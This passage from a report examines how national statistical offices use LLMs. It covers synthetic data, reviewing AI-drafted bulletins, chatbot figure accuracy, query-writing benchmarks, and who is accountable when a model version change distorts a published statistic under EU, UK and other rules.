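A clear label prevents two misunderstandings. Someone may recognise what looks like their own record and believe that the office has published it, which Yu calls perceived risk. Others may mistake the file for real data and publish results from it. People who receive a forwarded copy won't see a warning on the download page, so it makes sense to also put the word "synthetic" in the file name and in a column of the data.

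### Whether synthetic files should do more

Supporters of a larger role for synthetic data argue that confidential data do little good if hardly anyone can use them. America's DataHub let users compare a real dataset with synthetic versions of it, and the results agreed in nearly all cases, which surprised many participants. Turner and colleagues cite a project between Australian and Canadian hospitals in which a synthetic file gave results consistent with an analysis that left each hospital's data in place. The synthetic file took a month to set up, while the system for analyzing the data in place took a year and a half.

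Both examples show that synthetic files can work for analyses someone has compared with the real data, but not that they will work for other analyses. Turner and colleagues conclude that a public file suitable for any purpose is not currently achievable, because nobody can foresee every use. They also warn that standard errors from synthetic data can be too small, especially with deep generative models. The usual formula treats the records as real observations and omits the uncertainty the generator adds.

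Limiting the file to tested analyses creates another problem. Turner and colleagues ask why an office that has already run a regression on the real data, to check that the synthetic file gives the same answer, shouldn't just send the researcher the regression results. In van der Sangen's *Synthetic data opens up possibilities in the statistical field*, Christopher Jones of UNECE expects much wider use of synthetic data, but says that producing results directly from them would sacrifice accuracy, safety or both.

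A common compromise is to let researchers explore the synthetic file and have them, or the office's staff, run the final analysis on the real data. This catches relationships that exist only in the synthetic file, but not those that the synthesis has removed, because a researcher who sees no link between age and employment has no reason to test for one. Raab's approach reduces this risk by giving users a list of the relationships the file preserves. If age by employment is not on the list, users know that a missing link in the file is not evidence about the population.

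## Published text and answers to users

Staff at a statistical office can read AI drafts of bulletins, summaries, translations and metadata (descriptions of what a figure covers and how the office produced it) before releasing them. But a chatbot's answers reach users as soon as the model writes them, so staff can only test the chatbot in advance, limit what it does, or read a sample of its answers afterwards.

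### Checking a sentence part by part

Suppose an LLM drafts a bulletin from a table and writes "Unemployment rose to 4.4 percent." The table shows a rate of 4.4 percent for the second quarter and 4.3 percent for the first. The change has a 95 percent margin of error of 0.2 percentage points. A reviewer who only looks for 4.4 in the table will find it and may approve the sentence. She also has to check the word "rose", which the data don't establish because the 0.1-point change is smaller than its margin of error.

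| Part | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Is 4.4 in the table? | Yes |
| Unit | Is this a rate or a number of people? | A rate, but the sentence should say so |
| Period | Which quarter does it describe? | Missing |
| Population | Which ages and which area does it cover? | Missing |
| Direction | Is the new estimate higher? | Yes |
| Comparison | Higher than when? | Missing |
| Uncertainty | Is the rise larger than its margin of error? | No |
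| Cause | Does the sentence give a reason? | No |

The most serious fault is the word "rose". The interval for the true change runs from −0.1 to +0.3 points, so unemployment may have fallen. "Unemployment was unchanged" would also be too strong, because the data fit a rise of 0.2 points just as well as no change. A safer version is "The unemployment rate for people aged 15 to 74 was 4.4 percent in the second quarter and 4.3 percent in the first, a difference within the margin of error."

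Software can check the number, unit, period and population in a sentence against the table if the sentence states them. It can also work out the direction of change and flag the word "rose" whenever the change is smaller than its margin of error. It should use unrounded figures for this, because rounding can make a change look larger, as when rates of 4.34 and 4.36 percent appear as 4.3 and 4.4.

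A statistician has to decide whether the comparison is sensible. If the rate rises by 0.1 points in each of six quarters, each rise is within the margin of error, but the total of 0.6 points probably isn't. A bulletin that reports "no clear change" six times in a row would miss the trend. If the LLM adds "as high interest rates slowed hiring", the statistician can't check this against the table, so she needs other evidence or has to delete the clause. She may also know that the office changed the questionnaire that quarter, which the draft doesn't mention.

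### Automatic number checks

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, describes a way to check numbers automatically, developed at the World Bank:

1. A database supplies records, each with an indicator, a place, a period, a value and a unit.
2. The LLM writes the text and attaches a record's identifier to each number it takes from the database.
3. Separate software compares the number with the record and marks it as verified if they match. A number without an identifier gets no mark.

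The display software adds the mark, so the LLM can't produce it by writing "verified" in its text. But staff have to choose the matching rules carefully. One permitted rule rounds both numbers before comparing them, so if it rounds to whole numbers, it accepts 4.3 in place of 4.4.

The check also does not cover the words around the number. "Unemployment fell to 4.4 percent" would pass even if unemployment had risen to that level, and a sentence about young people would pass even if the LLM had attached the record for all ages. Solatorio limits the guarantee to the numbers and warns that users may take the mark as approval of the whole answer. Reviewers could make the same mistake through automation bias and skim any sentence whose numbers are all marked. For sentences that recur every month, an ordinary program that inserts figures into approved wording is safer than an LLM.

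Software can also compare the numbers in a translation with those in the original, if it allows for decimal commas. It should check units too, because a translator or an LLM can easily confuse percent with percentage points. A rise from 8.4 to 8.8 percent is 0.4 percentage points but almost 5 percent. A reader who knows both the language and the definitions still needs to check terms such as *erwerbslos* and *arbeitslos*. Metadata need equally careful reading, because a wrong definition can mislead everyone who later searches for the figure and carry over into the answers of chatbots that rely on it.

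### Documented errors

Documented errors in AI-written text published by statistical offices are hard to find. The closest evidence is a list of common mistakes in Eurostat's *Tutorial:AI guidelines* (2025), a guide for people who write its online articles. At that time, Eurostat had tested AI only for writing, because the European Commission's tool, GPT@EC, couldn't read data correctly. According to the list, writers should check that sources are accurate and that no critical information is missing. When updating an old text, they also have to put the new data in the prompt, because the tool doesn't pick up changes from a Word file. Otherwise, the tool could produce a well-written paragraph with last year's figures.

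Other parts of government have published such errors. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations in official or quasi-official documents embarrassed governments.

The lack of known cases from statistical offices is weak evidence of how often errors occur. Offices usually explain in a correction notice what was wrong with a figure, but not whether an LLM drafted the sentence, and they may never correct a missing caveat. Suppose offices have published 200 AI-drafted texts and 2 percent contain a serious error. If readers notice half of these errors and offices attribute one in ten of the errors noticed to AI, there is an 82 percent chance that no case is on record.

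### What reviewers changed in consultation summaries

A summary can also leave out something important, and reviewers can't find an omission by checking only what the summary contains. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) provides evidence on this from a related task. The tool uses Google's Gemini models to read free-text responses to public consultations and draft a list of themes. Staff then read a random sample of responses and edit the list, which takes an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses. The tool then marks which themes each response mentions.

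Staff split some themes in two and merged overlapping ones. They added themes the tool had missed, rewrote unclear titles and deleted themes that were irrelevant or too specific. In a separate review of the marks on individual responses, researchers found that the tool sometimes inferred too much from a response or misidentified whether it was positive or negative.

The tool scored higher when people saw its output first. In a blind test, it found 75 percent of the 165 themes people had identified on their own. In live use, its draft contained 90 percent of the 480 themes on the lists staff had edited. The F1 score for its marks was 0.75 in the blind test and 0.93 when researchers started from those marks and changed the ones they disagreed with.

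The department acknowledges that seeing the tool's answers may have influenced the reviewers. But the two tests used different sets of responses, and the department improved the tool between live pilots, so deference may not explain the whole gap. The report also cites an evaluation of Consult, a similar government tool, in which reviewers saw the AI's marks but changed them for 40 percent of responses. Consult's F1 score was 0.76.

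According to the Department for Transport, human review brings the chance of finding every main theme close to 100 percent. The live test can't confirm this because it used the staff-edited list as the right answer, so a theme that both the tool and the staff missed didn't count as an error. If a second team drew up its own list from the same responses, comparing the two lists would show how often this happens.

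The department made checking the individual marks optional, partly because users get confidence intervals for how common each theme is. But these intervals come from resampling the tool's marks, so they don't account for the tool's errors. Suppose 10 percent of 15,000 responses mention a theme, and the tool wrongly assigns it to another 5 percent. The estimate would be 15 percent, with an interval of about 14.4 to 15.6, well above the true 10 percent.

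The department had also hoped to use the model's internal probabilities to identify uncertain marks. The probabilities were close to 100% for every mark tested, including those reviewers considered wrong, so staff can't use them to choose which responses to check and need to check a random sample instead.

### Figures from general chatbots

Many people now ask a general chatbot for a statistic instead of visiting the statistical office's website. *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, March 2026), published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), concludes that such tools write well but often give incorrect figures that look plausible.

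Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT 25 times for a table of economic growth in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, based on the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. ChatGPT was right 34 percent of the time when they repeated the request ten times in one conversation, and 17 percent of the time when they made it in ten separate conversations. When they supplied the publication itself, it was right only 14 percent of the time.

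These percentages probably refer to the 56 figures in each table, since marking ten whole tables right or wrong could only give a multiple of 10 percent. Accuracy was surprisingly lower when ChatGPT was given the publication, but that result comes from just five requests in one conversation. The blog doesn't give the version of ChatGPT or the date of the test, so the results may not apply to current models.

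A small test on 4 and 5 June 2025 showed how much AI tools' answers can vary. As reported in the UK Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025), two data scientists asked a range of tools for the quarterly changes in UK GDP in 1973. The ONS figures were 4.9, 0.2, −0.9 and −0.4 percent. Google's Gemini got all four right, but the summary on Google's search page began with 9.6 and 6.5 percent. Microsoft Copilot was wrong the first time and right the second. Meta's Llama, running without a web search, gave four different answers to the same question.

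ChatGPT answered 5.0, 0.1, −0.9 and −0.4. It may have found older official figures instead of inventing them, because ONS had revised exactly the first two quarters and its website still had pages with different numbers. Users need to know the date of the figures to tell whether an answer is outdated or invented.

Newer tools with web search do better on well-known figures. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen models estimate 16 major US indicators every hour before their official release. As an additional check, they let the models continue for five days after the release, and the estimates moved to the published value. This task is easier than the one most users set, because news sites report these figures widely and each prompt specified the exact indicator, unit and type of change.

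Searching the web also exposes a model to bad sources. KIberblick's *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (2026) reports an experiment by Metehan Yesilyurt, who researches how companies appear in AI answers. In March 2026 he had GPT-4.1 write about 50,000 pages of unchecked statistics and put them online. Seven months later, an academic paper, a Qatari financial group's investment research and an Indian business publication had cited the figures. According to his analysis, these had spread mainly through ChatGPT.

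### Models that only write the query

The IMF built StatGPT to keep the LLM from producing figures itself. The model turns a user's question into a structured query, and the database of an official statistical agency returns the published figure. Tebrake and colleagues say users get the exact figure every time.

Even when an AI tool copies a published figure exactly, the figure may not be the one the user wanted. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) shows that a simple request for growth and inflation in the G7 countries could lead to about 20 sources and several indicators. A user who asks about inflation and means consumer prices might receive the GDP deflator, which covers the prices of everything a country produces.

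Errors can also occur after the query. In StatGPT, as the Market Research Society described it in 2025, the database's result goes back to an LLM, which writes the answer. The LLM could copy the number wrongly or describe it badly, so the answer needs an automatic number check or the original table next to it.

*Responsible AI in Official Statistics with Cantabular* (2026) describes a stricter design. Cantabular's software produces tables from confidential individual records. An LLM translates the user's request into a query, and established software calculates the table, applies the rules that protect people's identities and displays the result. The LLM never calculates or interprets anything. An earlier prototype, presented in Cantabular's *Webinar recording*, also wrote summaries of local areas, which would need the same checks as a bulletin.

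Even writing the query is difficult for LLMs. In *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*, Lageweg, Goes and colleagues (2026) tested four LLMs on 607 questions about data from Statistics Netherlands. Given the right tables, GPT-6 selected exactly the right data for 70 percent of the questions and Llama 4 for 31 percent. No model's output fully matched the expected answer more than 16 percent of the time, but this understates the models' ability, because many answers contained the right values and failed only because they left out columns such as the region or year.

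The most common mistake was to leave out a category or choose the wrong one, such as the wrong industry. Only 6.5 percent of the queries failed to run, so most faulty queries gave the user no warning. Comparing several models would not have caught every mistake, because all four models chose wrong categories for 15 percent of the English questions and 27 percent of the Dutch ones.

In practice, the system also has to find the right table. The benchmark's search tool returned every table needed in its top five results for 65 percent of the English questions and 56 percent of the Dutch ones. A better search tool would help, but real users also ask vaguer questions than those in the test. Experts had edited the test questions to match known answers, and the English ones tended to include every detail. The data could answer every test question, so the test doesn't show whether a model would report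 that a figure doesn't exist.

Some questions remain ambiguous even after the system has found the right topic. The UK Data Service (2025) gives the example of a 2011 census query about people who lived in Hackney and cycled to jobs in two other parts of London, Westminster and the City. The user might want one total or a separate figure for each destination. A chatbot is more useful if it asks the user which they want than if it guesses.

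### Keeping the caveats

An answer can give the right figure and still mislead if it leaves out a qualification. The OECD warns that the reference period, a footnote about revisions or notes on the method can be lost before a figure reaches the user. It cites a study in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research articles 30 times each and never mentioned a retraction. A model might similarly fail to mention that a statistical series has been withdrawn.

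A chatbot can mislead users by leaving out a condition. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's general chatbot, was 90 percent accurate in testing before it went live in May 2026. When a tax expert asked it about a pay rise from £99,000 to £100,000, it said that the tax-free childcare scheme had no upper income limit, although the limit is £100,000. A statistics chatbot with the same accuracy would get some detail wrong in 1,000 of every 10,000 answers.

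An office can reduce this risk by having the software, not the LLM, attach the official title, period, population, unit and footnotes to every figure. A user who asked about inflation could then see the words "GDP deflator" above the number. For survey estimates, the software can add the margin of error and avoid describing a change as a rise when it is within that margin. An outside company's chatbot may still quote the figure without these details.

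Staff can measure the remaining errors by reviewing a random sample of past questions. For each question, they should choose the table and categories themselves before looking at the model's query. If 5 percent of answers are wrong, a sample of 400 will contain about 20 errors, and the estimated error rate will have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Staff can then correct the metadata or change how the system handles similar questions. But users who have already received a wrong answer won't know about the correction unless the office can contact them.

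## Who answers for a published statistic

When a statistical office publishes a wrong figure, the person who could have noticed the error often could not have stopped the release. This was already true when clerks coded every record, but clerks and their supervisors worked for the office, while the supplier of an LLM is usually outside it.

### One wrong figure, step by step

Suppose a statistical office uses an outside supplier's LLM to code workers by industry. The supplier withdraws the current version, and the office switches to the next one. As in the earlier comparison of two model versions, both code about 97.4 percent of workers correctly, but the reported share of one industry rises from 6.15 to 7.1 percent while its true share stays at 5 percent. In a country with 5 million employed people, the office would report a false gain of almost 50,000 workers in that industry in its next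 bulletin.

| Party | What they can know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the model | How the new version differs from the old one | The model, and how long the old version stays available |
| Owner of the coding tool | Which version coded which records, and its test scores | The version, the prompt and the confidence threshold |
| Survey team | The questions people answered and what they wrote | The questionnaire and the interviewers' instructions |
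| Methodologist | The size and direction of the errors, if people have coded a sample | The sample, the correction and the limits for a test |
| Analyst | Whether the figure fits earlier months and other sources | The text of the bulletin, and whether to query the figure |
| Person who approves release | What the others report | Whether the office publishes, waits or adds a warning |

The tool's owner tests the new version on the gold-standard set, finds the same accuracy as before and switches to it. The survey team has changed nothing and sees nothing odd in the answers. The analyst knows that a few employers in the industry have been hiring and finds the rise believable. The person who approves the release sees a good test result and a plausible explanation, and signs off. The methodologist could have found the error by running both versions on the April records and comparing the totals,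 but nobody told her about the switch.

Everyone did the job they had, so blaming one of them afterwards wouldn't prevent the next error. The office has to give someone the missing task. For example, it could require the tool's owner to report every new version to the methodologist, who would compare the industry shares from the old and new versions and block the switch if any share moved by more than an agreed limit. People would then code a sample blind to find out which version was closer to the truth.

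This works only if the old version stays available long enough for the comparison, which depends on the contract. A supplier can promise advance notice, a period of overlap or a fixed version for a year. But it can't answer for the figure, because it doesn't know how the office's rules separate one industry from another, and it often isn't allowed to see the records. An office that runs an open model on its own hardware, as Statistics Netherlands does, can decide when to change versions.

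The person who approves the release has the most authority and the least first-hand knowledge. In this case, it would have helped to ask whether the processing had changed since the previous month and how any change had affected the totals.

### What the international and UK rules require

The most widely accepted rules are ten principles that the UN General Assembly endorsed in 2014. European statisticians first adopted them in 1991, according to the United Nations Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*. Under the second principle, statistical agencies choose their methods and procedures on strictly professional grounds. Under the third, headed "Accountability and Transparency", they explain their sources, methods and procedures according to scientific standards.

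Neither principle requires a person to see every record. But choosing a model version is a choice of method, so statisticians should make it for statistical reasons. An office that switches versions only because the supplier has withdrawn the old one is not fully in control of its method.

UNECE has also produced a framework on the responsible use of AI in official statistics. Its summary, reproduced by The Living Library, lists fairness, accountability, transparency and validity among the principles and describes the framework as practical guidance with examples. An office that adopts it still has to turn "accountability" into tasks for named people.

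The UK's rules are more specific about who decides. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) gives the main role to the chief statistician or, in a government department, the Head of Profession for Statistics. Staff need this person's approval for their choice of methods, major revisions and new official statistics. Producers must give staff clear roles, carry out proportionate quality assurance and, where possible, measure error, including bias. They must also tell users in advance about planned changes to methods that will affect the figures.

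These practices don't settle whether a new model version is a change of method. If it is, the Head of Profession should approve it and users should hear about it beforehand. If it is only a software update, the tool's owner can install it without asking anyone. The effect on the figures seems a better test than what the change is called. A new version that moves an industry's share by a percentage point is a change of method for anyone who uses the series.

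In its 2026 report on the statistical system, the Office for Statistics Regulation said that producers should apply the Code to AI as they would to other statistical methods or models. The regulator was also updating its guidance on models so that it clearly applies to AI. The new version is to cover human oversight, clear accountability for outputs, and whether an AI tool is worth its cost. The regulator recommended that the National Statistician's Office set out how existing standards apply to AI.

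The revised guidance does not seem to have appeared by late November 2026, when the website of the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) still carried *Guidance for Models* (2022), by Barrington, Baseley and Hodge. In that edition, OSR states that it is not a regulatory document for machine learning or AI and that it offers no technical guidance on designing models. These limits mattered less in 2024, when OSR knew of no official statistics that producers had made with AI, but ONS has since put an LLM-based coder into production.

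### Rules in other countries

German official statistics relies mainly on laws and quality rules that were not written with AI in mind. Dumpert (2025), in *On the Interplay of Legal Requirements, Quality Aspects and Ethical Risks*, explains that the law always treats the statistical office as the actor, not the algorithm it uses. The European quality framework makes the managers of statistical offices solely responsible for deciding on methods. Courts and parliaments must also be able to review what the office did, so it can't use a tool if nobody can follow or document the essential steps.

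Germany has added binding quality guidelines for machine-learning projects. They cover accuracy, robustness, explainability, reproducibility, timeliness and cost-effectiveness. The accuracy guideline, for example, requires staff to document why they chose a method.

Dumpert does not regard it as critical if a model assigns a person to the wrong occupation, as long as the statistics themselves meet the accuracy requirements. On this view, an office can answer for a figure without anyone having seen each code behind it, but it has to measure the error in the totals, including those for small groups. Dumpert also describes fairness at the level of the statistics, which should not systematically overstate or understate any subgroup.

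Statistics Canada has set up an Office of Responsible AI that reviews AI systems, trains staff and advises teams, according to *Navigating Responsible AI*, a slide deck from December 2024 (Sarakinos, 2024). The office's planned products include a registry of AI systems, scorecards and exercises in which people try to make a system fail. A registry could help with the April error, because the office could look up every survey that uses the same model.

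The slides also contain a draft table that matches checks to types of use. Systems for statistical production get checks of data quality and methodological rigour, while tools for internal efficiency get a security assessment and a "light" responsible-AI review. The table lists automated classification among the internal tools. If that includes coding survey answers, a model that affects published employment figures would get the lighter review. An office that sorts its tools by type also has to check how their output is used, because the same classifier can sort internal documents or code census responses.

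In the United States, the American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Ethical AI Principles for Statistical Practitioners* asks statisticians and their organisations to be able to audit and justify the AI systems they use or help develop. This professional guidance does not bind federal agencies, but it makes no exception for models built by others. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025), however, cites a comparison of codes for statisticians in which the codes agreed most on credibility, transparency and trust, and somewhat less on accountability.

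The US Census Bureau has a more concrete standard, which holds its LLM coder to the same 6 percent error limit as its clerks. The limit doesn't restrict the bias in a total, but an auditor can check whether the model meets it, which is hard to do with a general principle.

Ukraine's statistical office announced a draft AI policy in December 2026. According to Interfax-Ukraine, it covers statistical production, supporting work such as program code and metadata, administration, and services for users and respondents. Statistics Sweden's policy covers almost the same four areas. Under the Ukrainian draft, staff may use only approved tools, specialists keep control of the results, and the office will tell users when it has used AI to produce official statistics. The office still has to discuss the draft with staff and formally approve it.

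The announcement does not specify which specialists control the results, or whether they check individual outputs or only totals. This will matter soon, because the office has declared 2027 its year of AI. It already runs a chatbot, also called StatGPT, that had about 155 users a day in November and uses models available through a partnership with Microsoft. Before his dismissal that month, the office's head, Arsen Makarchuk, said he wanted the chatbot to advise businesses on the new industry classification that Ukraine is introducing on 1 January 2027. If the chatbot gives a business the wrong code, the error could end up in the data the office collects from that business, so someone has to answer for the chatbot's advice as well as for the statistics.

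### The EU's exemption for reviewed text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to label certain AI-generated texts. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed some other duties, but Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* confirms that it left Article 50(4) and its date unchanged.

The duty covers text that an organisation publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets "published" to mean accessible to an indeterminate and fairly large number of unrelated readers. Matters of public interest include economic developments that the public may debate, so a bulletin on unemployment would almost certainly qualify.

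The office doesn't need a label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Checking only spelling and grammar doesn't count. Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication.

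This could reward nominal review, because readers can't see how carefully someone read a text. Suppose an office publishes 200 AI-drafted bulletins a year. Checking each one carefully for thirty minutes takes 100 hours a year, while glancing at each for two minutes takes less than seven. The glance doesn't meet the Commission's definition, but the bulletin appears without a label either way. An authority would have to ask for evidence to tell the difference.

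Taking that risk can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and the person or organisation with editorial responsibility can't blame the model. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the exemption no longer applies if AI makes material changes to a text after sign-off. If someone asks an LLM to shorten an approved bulletin and it changes "a difference within the margin of error" to "a rise", the office has to review the bulletin again or label it.

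Even a sincerely reviewed text can contain errors, because the definition covers who reads it and how, but not how many errors they find. The coding experiments showed that a qualified reviewer who examines the substance can still miss a third or more of the errors.

The article also applies only to text, not to the process behind a number. If a statistician writes the bulletin herself, the reported 7.1 percent needs no label under Article 50(4), even though an LLM coded nearly every record behind it. Users have to rely on statistical codes, such as the UN's third principle, to learn about the LLM's role. A different paragraph covers chatbots. An office that develops one and offers it under its own name must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

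An office can avoid the incentive for nominal review by disclosing AI use even when it doesn't have to. The Australian Bureau of Statistics did so with its draft occupation classification and described the human review. Choi and colleagues report that no stakeholder raised concerns about the use of AI. People who comment on a draft classification are probably more interested in the details than most readers of an unemployment bulletin, so this doesn't show how the public would react. But a note such as "An AI tool drafted this text, and a statistician checked every figure and comparison against the tables" would be more useful than no label or a label that only says AI was used.

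### Records that let someone answer

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) has published the rules for its own official statistics. Under these rules, each team agrees on a list of checks in advance, using earlier quality assurance logs and known errors. Staff then log who did each check, what follow-up was necessary, and what they left out for lack of time. Before publication, the responsible analyst signs a statement that summarises the checks and any weaknesses in the figures. A senior statistician considers this statement before giving final approval.

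For a figure that involves an LLM, the log must also include the exact model version. Suppose the office in the example had instead switched versions in the middle of April, so that each version coded half of that month's records. The reported share would have been about 6.6 percent instead of 7.1. If a blind-coded sample later showed that the new version overstated the share by 2.1 points, and staff subtracted that from the figure for the whole month, they would get 4.5 percent instead of 5. If every code carried a version number, they could correct each half separately.

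The prompt needs a version number too, because adding an instruction to choose the most common industry when in doubt could shift the totals as much as a new model. Choi and colleagues report that the UNECE project planned to develop good practice on prompt versions and quality assurance guidelines for writing prompts. The office should also keep the codes the model assigned, because nobody can rerun a model once its supplier has withdrawn it.

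A log can itself become a formality. An entry such as "codes checked: yes" is of very little use to the person who approves the release. A more useful entry gives the number of records people checked, how many the model had wrongly placed in the industry and how many it had wrongly left out. The log should also show whether the reviewers saw the model's answers, because that affects how to interpret the number of corrections.

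People outside a statistical office can learn about a tool from its transparency record. ONS has published one for Survey Assist, which covers the tool's purpose, data and safeguards. Under current plans, nobody will individually review the questions and codes Survey Assist produces in operation. The record lists a model that Google has since replaced. An office has to update the record with each important change to the tool and keep the old versions for anyone who uses older figures.

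After an error, the office needs to record the cause internally and publish a notice. DSIT encourages its teams to keep error logs that give the date of each error, how it was found, its severity, its cause and the steps taken to prevent another. The published example has no field for AI. Adding one for the tool, its version and its part in the error would help fill the gap in evidence on errors in AI-written text and could help teams plan their next round of checks.

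Under the UK Code, producers must publish corrections as soon as possible and be clear about the nature and scale of the change. DSIT has a separate policy for this, which it updated in May (DSIT, 2026). For the April error, a useful notice would give the old and corrected shares, list the months affected and explain that the rise came from a change of model. It should also name any other series that used the same model. A notice that said only "We have corrected a processing error" would leave users guessing whether the employment figures for other industries were wrong too.

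### Whether the existing rules are enough

In *AI models can 'lend false confidence' to blind spots in data*, Bhardwaj reports a speech on 29 June 2026 by P. K. Mishra, Principal Secretary to India's Prime Minister. Mishra asked whether the statistical system could audit and explain a figure that a model had filled in or estimated early, and take responsibility for it as it does for a survey result. He called such questions a reason for more rigour, not for hesitation about AI.

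Dumpert argues that the existing rules suffice if offices implement them strictly. He looked at six risks, including wrong statistics, leaks of confidential data and handing responsibility to an algorithm, and found that law or quality rules already covered all except the environmental impact of AI. He limits this conclusion to work on data in statistical production and excludes generative AI used for summaries, translations and other documents.

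The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation reasons similarly. Its *A model's journey to trustworthiness, quality and value* describes AI as complex statistical modelling, so guidance on statistical models applies to it. This is a good argument for holding AI to the same standards of accuracy and openness. But a regression's coefficients stay the same until the statistical office estimates them again, whereas a supplier can replace an LLM on its own schedule. Rules for conventional models don't necessarily cover what staff should do when that happens.

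The ONS paper *AI and quality in official statistics* takes a position between the two, describing the existing assurance frameworks for analysis as robust but suggesting that they may need adapting to AI. ONS started by gathering evidence on the likelihood and impact of quality risks, using prototypes for tasks such as linking data and extracting text from PDF files. A rule that someone must assure quality is hard to follow while there is no agreed way to evaluate LLM outputs.

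Mishra's three verbs lead to different answers for the April figure. The office can audit the figure without seeing the model's internal workings if it has kept the codes and versions and has people code a random sample blind. Tam's protocol for new methods would also use an auditor who did not help build the tool, which a large office can arrange more easily than a small one.

Staff can explain how the tool works, which records went to clerks and how large the errors were. They can't reliably say why the model put one particular army chef under restaurants, and asking the model would not settle it. Explaining the procedure and its measured errors is probably enough for a published total, but it would not be enough if the code decided whether the chef received a benefit.

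The statistical office is already legally responsible for the figure, as Dumpert shows. In practice, it must also be able to change the figure or do without the model. Mishra raised a related question about records that other ministries generate. India's statistics ministry used to design the survey, draw the sample and own the estimate, and he asked how to preserve its independence when it no longer controls the source. Using an outside company's LLM to process the data raises a similar problem.

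The existing codes therefore establish who answers for a figure, but they are less useful for deciding what that person must have checked, especially when a supplier changes the model. An office can write those rules itself, setting a limit on how far a new version may move any published total and naming the person who can refuse that version. If the supplier has withdrawn the old version, refusal is practical only if the office has another way to code the month's records, such as an older program or enough trained clerks to publish in less detail until it has a working model again.
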